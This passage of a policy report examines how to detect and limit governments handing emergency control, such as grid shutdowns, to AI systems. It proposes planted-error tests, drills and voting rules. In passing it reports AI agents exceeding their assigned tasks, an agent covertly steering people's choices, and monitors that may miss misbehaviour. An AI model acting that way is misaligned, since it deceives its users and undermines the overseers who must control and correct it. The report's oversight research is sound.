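| Operations: no working manual fallback | Check the date and result of the last full drill | The grid operator | Drills are too risky during the attacks |
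| Persistence: renewal without review | Check whether outsiders published an evaluation before the vote | The legislature | A committee reviewed the system in private |

### Opinion and rhetoric

Falling trust in officials often has nothing to do with AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44% of US adults had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, that share rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, much as one would expect after a change of president. A more informative poll would show that the same people who had lost trust in officials now wanted AI to decide.

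The wording of the questions matters a lot. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that in global survey research on AI by the Collective Intelligence Project, 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes 58% as trusting chatbots *more* than their representatives. If both reports use the same answers, the second claim doesn't follow from them, because some people may trust both chatbots and officials. The share who trust a chatbot but not officials could be between 30% and 58%.

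Trusting a chatbot is also different from wanting it to govern. In another survey round, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the project asked about this in three rounds between March and August 2025, so the answers could show a trend. But a poll meant to detect a surrender of control would also have to ask whether people should be able to take the power back.

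AI companies might notice a change in behaviour before pollsters do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the AI as an authority figure and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Conversations that could disempower users became more common over time in the feedback data, for reasons the paper could not establish. However, people who let a chatbot write messages to their partners may still want humans to run critical systems such as the power grid.

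Rhetoric is easier to count than to judge. When a minister says that only AI is fast enough, an observer should check whether the claim justifies the power the minister is asking for. A fault that spreads within a second is a good reason to automate shutdowns, but no reason to let the system choose which districts get power back the following week. Calling debate dangerous is more worrying, because legislatures don't debate individual shutdowns and so wouldn't delay them. A government may need to hide a software flaw until engineers have fixed it, but it can still debate openly who should control the grid.

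Calm polls and speeches would not rule out a surrender, because officials can delegate decisions without any public demand.

### What the law permits

An open-ended mandate is a weak sign by itself because such mandates are common. Dozens of countries had pandemic measures with no time limit, and most did not become dictatorships. Waiving tests can also be reasonable. A law that postpones a test until a fixed date is less worrying than one that cancels it.

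A law's wording can also stay the same while the AI system's power grows. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. A legislature could demand such a list for the grid. On the first day, the list might have one entry, disconnecting a line to contain a fault. If by day 90 it also included rationing power between districts, legislators would know that the law they were renewing now gave the system more power than when they passed it.

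### Planted errors

An override rate near zero doesn't show whether engineers trust the system blindly or the system hardly ever makes mistakes. Automatic monitoring at AI companies raises a similar problem. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026, and its automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

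Planting test errors can show whether engineers reject few recommendations because the system is usually right or because they have stopped checking. Suppose the law requires an engineer to approve any power grid shutdown that can wait a few minutes. In one month, the system recommends 1,000 of these shutdowns, and the engineers reject two. That month, a tester also secretly adds 50 wrong recommendations, which the software stops from reaching the grid even if an engineer approves them.

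If the engineers reject 45 of the 50 planted errors, they catch about 90% of errors, so their two other rejections suggest that the system made only about two real mistakes. If they reject just five, they catch about 10%, and the same two rejections suggest about 20 real mistakes, 18 of which went through. These estimates assume that both rejections were correct and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Engineers who caught all of 20 planted errors could plausibly still miss up to 14% of such errors.

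The results also depend on how hard the planted errors are to spot. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who were checking an AI judge of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, but only 29% when the AI's score was off by two points, compared with 55% when it was off by four. An operator could therefore get a good result by planting only obvious errors. The experts also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct outputs. Testers need to count these false alarms, because an engineer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

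American airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a fictional gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag to test whether the screener notices. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports had reported no results from these tests in 2013. Software problems had left the feature turned off on some new machines for long periods.

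In a separate programme, local staff sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. When a contractor repeated those tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that airports had struggled to keep their own tests secret, partly because screeners recognised the testers. The grid operator would have the same problem, so outsiders should plant the errors.

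For shutdowns too fast for an engineer to approve, testers could instead plant faulty entries in the logs that people examine afterwards.

Checklists are easier to use but reveal less. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) gives examples of checklist items, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the supervisor knows about people's tendency to overtrust AI. A control room could pass every item and still miss 90% of planted errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like human control "fictional human oversight". It suggests examining near misses and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

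Catching an error is of little use if nobody can run the grid without the system. The operator could test whether engineers still can by having them take over for a day, and could estimate how long it would take to restore manual control permanently. If that estimate grows from one renewal to the next, the country is moving towards a surrender of control, even if the legislature holds careful hearings each time.

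### Reporting by AI companies

A government that wants to monitor its supplier also needs to know who makes decisions inside the company. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, called for a common standard for reporting how much of their research AI companies have handed to AI. Its paper, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, recommends that a US government standards centre write the standard and that outsiders check what companies report.

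Some companies already publish figures. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. But IT之家 reports that Claude itself studied how the work was done, and that a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Apollo wants companies to report each kind of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, because an average can hide such a line.

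Apollo also wants companies to list the decisions they reserve for humans, such as releasing a model, and to report every case in which an AI made one anyway. To check whether human reviewers catch errors, companies would plant some and measure how many deliberately flawed proposals their staff reject and how many planted flaws get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Apollo cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting.

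Another proposed measure is how long people take to stop a problem. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to shut the agent down. A crisis could make such delays much longer. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged records a week. At that rate, they would need nearly two years to review 5,000 flags from one incident. They could presumably work faster, but Apollo doubts that this would be enough in a severe incident.

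Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions and how often AI-generated work contains defects under different levels of human oversight. They would be particularly concerned if these two rose together. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

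Secrecy already limits what outsiders can report. METR, an independent evaluator, explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which may well be true, but readers can't check the conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that material was missing. Apollo obtained a similar right for its pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope.

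### Adapting democracy indices

Researchers who measure democratic decline could add questions about AI to their surveys. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts, who help measure over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories. These experts could also judge whether a country's legislature is able, in practice, to end an AI system's authority over electricity or policing within a month.

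The experts would know more about courts and parliaments than about control rooms, so their answers would need support from drills and planted errors. An annual index is also slow, since a legislature could renew a 90-day law four times before the next report came out. Some indicators are updated even less often. The V-Dem Institute, for example, assesses elections only in years when a country holds national ones. During the pandemic, however, the institute published scores every few months, and it could do the same in another emergency.

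### How much should a sign change anyone's mind?

Even a good sign will mostly produce false alarms if surrenders are rare. Suppose that 1 emergency in 100 leads to a surrender, and that a sign appears in 80% of those emergencies and 10% of the others. These figures are invented, but they show what would happen in 10,000 emergencies:

| | Lead to surrender | Do not | Chance of surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
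| All emergencies | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One sign appears | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| Two independent signs appear | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| Two signs with a common cause appear | 72 | 495 | 13% |

A single sign raises the chance that an emergency will lead to a surrender from 1% to about 7.5%, which is a good reason to inspect the control room but a poor one to switch the system off during an attack. A second sign raises the chance to about 39% if the two are independent, meaning that seeing one makes the other no more likely, both among emergencies that lead to a surrender and among those that don't. If only 1 emergency in 1,000 led to a surrender, the same two signs would raise the chance to 6%.

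Signs with a common cause add less evidence because they partly repeat the same information. A long blackout, for example, could both lower trust in ministers and lead those ministers to say that only AI is fast enough. The last row of the table assumes that once the first sign has appeared, the second follows in 90% of the emergencies that lead to surrender and 50% of the others. Some pairs of signs overlap even more. If the operator removes its reviewers, overrides stop automatically, so the second sign adds almost no information.

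No emergency so far has led to a surrender to AI, so researchers could estimate how often each sign gives a false alarm, for example by checking how many past emergency laws had no end date. For the same reason, they can't estimate how often a sign would appear before a real surrender. They could use Weimar Germany and Robodebt as substitutes, but signs chosen to fit those cases will naturally fit them. Fujimoto and Benz see a similar gap in research on gradual disempowerment, which still lacks a formal framework, and warn that people might cede authority before anyone detects the change.

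The time it takes to restore manual control needs less of this kind of validation than the other signs do, because it directly measures how hard it would be to take control back, which is part of what surrender means.

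## Which safeguards could keep emergency delegation to AI limited and reversible?

The most important safeguard is trained staff who can still do the work without the AI system. Expiry dates, court orders and stop buttons all assume that people can take over, so they achieve little if nobody can. They are still useful because they require a government to decide openly whether an emergency power should continue. But in the United States since 1976, this kind of requirement has easily become a formality. International commitments on human control of AI are mostly unwritten or unfinished.

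### Making each renewal harder

A sunset clause stops an emergency power from continuing just because nobody got round to ending it. Its main weakness is that the majority that granted the power can usually renew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed that each renewal should need more votes than the last. In a legislature with 200 seats, the rule would work like this:

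| Period | Who must agree | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone | None |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority | 101 |
| Next two months | 60% | 120 |
| Next two months | 70% | 140 |
| Every later extension | 80% | 160 |

By the last stage, 41 members could end the emergency. Ackerman expected leaders to use their powers more mildly from the start because they would soon need the opposition's votes. The rule also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak, since they can vote for the emergency when it is popular and against it a few months later. The first vote that needs 60% would come after about three months, which is when research on public opinion finds that the usual rally behind a leader starts to fade.

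People have less motive to declare an emergency if someone else gains the power. In the Roman Republic, a consul named somebody else as dictator. Ackerman thought it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis began, so he proposed dividing control of information instead. Opposition members would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, see every document immediately and report to the legislature before each vote. He admitted that his voting rule makes this oversight more necessary, because a government that needs its opponents' votes has a stronger reason to hide its mistakes. If the emergency powers were delegated to an AI system, the committee would also need the supplier's records.

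South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of the rule. A simple majority can extend a state of emergency once, and later extensions need 60%. But during the COVID-19 pandemic the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, which lets a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted two years. The government declared another in February 2023 because of chronic power cuts and ended it after two months. The disaster law gives narrower powers, so using it may have been the more moderate choice, but it also avoided the votes needed to extend a state of emergency.

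France got around an expiry date by making several of its emergency measures permanent before its state of emergency ended in 2017, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. These included restrictions on people's movement without a warrant. A rising-majority rule would therefore have to cover any law that grants the same powers, whatever its title.

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) objects to talk of leaving the ordinary constitution behind in times of danger. AI raises a different problem if nobody can run the power grid without it. Nearly everyone will then vote to renew the system's authority out of necessity, and an 80% majority will be mistaken for enthusiasm.

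### The National Emergencies Act in practice

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires presidents to declare emergencies publicly and renew them every year. It was also meant to let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress can still pass a joint resolution by simple majority, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, but the president can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, a threshold Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, considers effectively impossible to reach.

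In 2019, the House voted by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. An American emergency can therefore survive with the support of just over a third of one house, while Ackerman's rule would eventually require the support of four-fifths to continue it. Congress can end an emergency when the president agrees, as it did in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency.

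Annual renewal has mostly become routine. The oldest emergency on the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of November 1979, and the president renewed it again in November 2025. The 2024 notice renewing the September 2001 emergency, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives little reason beyond "the terrorist threat continues". The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported 34 emergencies in force in October 2019, and POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* later reported more than 40. Most are the legal basis for economic sanctions against foreigners, which makes their age less alarming.

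Emergencies that concern domestic policy are more worrying. Diamond counted emergency orders outside the main sanctions law and found that Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any president since 2000 had issued in four or eight years. One declared an energy emergency because the country supposedly produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration was obstructing wind power. Trump renewed it in January 2026 without further explanation. Diamond works for an environmental law centre that opposes these policies, but it is hard to reconcile obstructing wind power with a claimed energy shortage.

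Courts can stop a president from using emergency powers beyond what a law allows, as they did with Trump's global tariffs in February 2026. But nearly 100 emergency provisions have no meaningful restriction except that the president must declare an emergency, and courts often decline to judge whether an emergency exists. A law that delegates power to AI would be easier to enforce if it named facts a court could check, such as an attack on the grid within the past 30 days.

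Some members of Congress want to reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. The 2019 version of their bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, gave Congress 30 days to approve an emergency. A 2025 reform bill allows 20 "session days", which could take much longer than 20 calendar days because Congress doesn't sit every day. In April 2026, Diamond expected Trump to veto any such reform.

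### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its detailed rules on human oversight don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, so an AI system that orders grid shutdowns would probably count.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act aims to prevent people from being nominally in charge of a system they can't understand or stop. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe halt, all "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't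 require anyone to be present. This suits a grid fault that spreads within a second, but it leaves a lot of room for argument about what counts as being able to override the system.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid operator that installed an AI system during an emergency in early 2027 might therefore never have to comply, while a public operator would have more than three years to do so.

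The Act also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A government could call attacks on the grid a matter of national security and argue that the Act doesn't apply. The word "exclusively" limits this argument, because a system that also handles storms and ordinary faults has a civilian purpose.

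Article 46 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets a national authority permit urgent use of a high-risk system before the full assessment is complete. The permission lasts for a limited period and can be given, for example, to protect lives or key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 14. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. In the most urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the national authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the system's results.

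Article 46 has applied since August 2026, but there is little for it to suspend until the main requirements take effect. It also suits some systems better than others. Police can delete a list of suspects that an unauthorised system produced, but a blackout caused by a grid system can't be undone, and stopping such a system at once is safe only if engineers are ready to take over. The article doesn't say how long a "limited period" may last.

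### Can people oversee these systems at all?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like Article 14 can do harm by making bad systems look safe. He compared the assumptions in 41 laws and policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. People often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly overrode algorithms, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. Explanations did not reliably help, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

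Green also thinks these rules shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. On the grid, a minister could similarly blame the engineer on duty for a shutdown that no engineer had time to assess.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) supports Green. It cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when it wasn't. Asking a person to approve each decision might therefore become less useful as AI improves.

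Defenders of human oversight accept much of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight easily fails and can create an illusion of control. They want organisations to judge it by how much harm it prevents and to arrange it in layers. One person might correct individual decisions, others might look for patterns over weeks, and compliance officers could force changes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that someone who watches a system from outside and can intervene may protect people better than someone who has to sign every decision but never reads them.

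*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. All four are necessary. An engineer who has a stop button but can't tell an attack from a faulty sensor has causal power without the relevant knowledge. An engineer whose bonus depends on keeping the system running may lack fitting intentions.

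These replies explain how oversight could work, but they give little evidence that it usually does. Green proposes instead that an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public would then help decide whether to approve the algorithm. This process would be hard to carry out during an attack, so a government would need to complete it beforehand.

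Green's evidence mostly concerns whether people improve individual decisions, but keeping people involved also helps make delegation reversible. Even if an engineer doesn't make this week's shutdown decisions more accurate, the legislature can still return control of the grid to that engineer.

### Keeping a way back

A fixed list of decisions that AI may not take, such as which district gets power back first, stops its authority from spreading to tasks that don't need speed. Written rules are not enough, since AI agents in the Hugging Face incident acted beyond their assigned tasks. The operator should also withhold the passwords and connections needed for other tasks. A new kind of attack may call for an action nobody thought to include in the list. Officials will then want to add to it quickly, so additions should expire within days unless the legislature approves them.

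With a staffed manual fallback, a legislature that has the legal power to end a delegation won't be afraid to use it. Such a fallback proved useful in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers took over the controls of three electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

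The obvious weakness of keeping spare engineers is cost. They look wasteful in every year without an emergency, so managers will want to cut them. Organisations do sometimes rebuild a skill they have let go. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, after nearly two decades without them, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. But it had time to do this before any attack, while a grid operator might have to rebuild its skills during one.

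Shutdown drills test whether the fallback works before anyone needs it. They can also cause accidents, as in 1986, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test. A grid operator should therefore start with a single region when demand is low, and stop the drill if a real attack begins.

Contracts can keep the state from being locked in to one supplier. They should give the state ownership of the logs and settings, and require the supplier to keep the system running for a fixed period after the state gives notice. The EU's Data Act does something similar for cloud services by limiting how much notice a provider can demand from a customer who wants to leave. But switching suppliers only ends the state's dependence on one company, and people don't regain control if the replacement is another AI system.

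### What governments have promised one another

If rival states credibly promised to keep humans in control, that would weaken one of the strongest reasons to delegate, the fear that the other side already has. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

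The same month, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's November 2026 article *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write a text and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

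Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 G20 presidency. In its November 2026 announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Undertaking | In writing? | Binding? | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | China's general statement; nothing on military decisions | No | Almost nothing without agreed definitions and access |
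| UN rules on autonomous weapons | A decision to draft them | Undecided | Perhaps tests and records of use, if the text requires them |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal | Not yet an agreement | Whether countries report incidents and admit independent inspectors |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, but oversight rules start in December 2027 | Design, documents and staffing, except in excluded military and security systems |

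Promises about the most dangerous uses are therefore the least binding. They may still help a little, because an official who opposes automating a weapon can quote the president's promise when arguing with colleagues, even if no foreign inspector can check whether it is kept.

### Preparing the public

Agreeing on a plan before a crisis means frightened officials don't have to invent one during it. Under Sweden's Styrel scheme for electricity shortages, local and regional authorities rank important users such as hospitals in advance, and grid operators use the ranking if they have to cut some customers off. People have already settled much of the question of fairness, which leaves less for an AI system to decide. But a plan can go out of date, and the next crisis may not resemble the one it was written for.

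Independent confirmation of a threat guards against invented and exaggerated crises, provided that the law names the investigators in advance and gives them access before the vote on delegation. Even then, they may be unable to say with confidence who carried out a cyberattack, so the law could require them to establish only whether attacks happened and how many.

Citizens also need a way to contest decisions, because they may notice mistakes that officials miss or prefer to ignore. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions based on high-risk AI, but it leaves out systems for critical infrastructure. A family that lost power because of an AI system would have no right to an explanation under that article. Published outage figures for every district would reveal more than one family's complaint, because people could see whether the same places kept losing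 power.

### What safeguards cost

Safeguards can lead to deaths by delaying a useful response. In February 2020, some American university laboratories had working COVID-19 tests but couldn't use them on patients without emergency authorisation from the regulator, while the government's own test was faulty. The regulator relaxed the rule on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading for weeks. The rule was reasonable, since a bad test can lead infected people to believe they are healthy.

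Safeguards such as sunset clauses, drills and opposition-led committees don't slow the emergency response. Requiring approval before each action does slow it, so this makes sense only for decisions that can wait. For the rest, a government can act first and ask for approval soon afterwards, as Article 46 and the first week of Ackerman's scheme both allow.

Drills do add some risk. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious blackout was 1% a month with the AI system and 5% a month without it, while the operator rebuilt its staff. Suppose that engineers who stay in practice could run the grid by hand at a risk of 2% a month. If they did so one day a week, the total risk over 90 days would rise from about 3.0% to 3.4%, but the risk over four months without the AI system would fall from about 19% to 8%. The drills are worth the added risk if there is a reasonable chance that the legislature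 will want to end the arrangement. If it never does, the country will have taken on slightly more risk for no benefit.

### The 90-day law, rewritten

With these safeguards, the law in the invented country would look quite different:

| | Original law | Rewritten law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The legislature votes on the ministers' account of the attacks | Ministers may act alone for 7 days; foreign engineers check the logs before the legislature votes |
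| Scope | Grid shutdowns | Only disconnections that must happen within seconds |
| Renewal | A simple majority | 60% on day 90, 70% on day 150, 80% from day 210 |
| Oversight | None specified | An opposition-led committee sees all records, including the supplier's |
| Staff | None specified | Qualified engineers on every shift, who run the grid by hand one day a week |
| Supplier | None specified | The state owns the logs, and the supplier must give six months of support after notice |
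| Public | None specified | A ranking of essential users agreed beforehand, and weekly outage figures for each district |

The safeguards change very little on the first day. The AI system still disconnects failing lines as fast as before, so the hackers don't get more time.

Suppose that on day 90, 110 of the 200 legislators want to renew the system's authority. The system would keep that authority under the original law but lose it under the rewritten one, which requires 120 votes for renewal. The engineers would take over that day, and the system would only advise them. Ending its authority would raise the risk of a serious blackout from 1% to 2% a month, an increase that a legislator could defend to voters.

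A failed drill should require the operator to hire and train more engineers, and the committee should tell the legislature immediately. The failure should not switch the system off automatically, since that would remove it when nobody could replace it. If the engineers failed a drill in the third week, the operator would still have about ten weeks to fix the problem before the vote.

The higher voting thresholds are also risky, because if the attacks continued after day 210, 41 legislators could end a defence that the other 159 wanted to keep, perhaps in exchange for something unrelated. Unless the constitution protects the rule, a simple majority could also repeal it, although the government would then have to vote openly to make its own emergency powers easier to keep.
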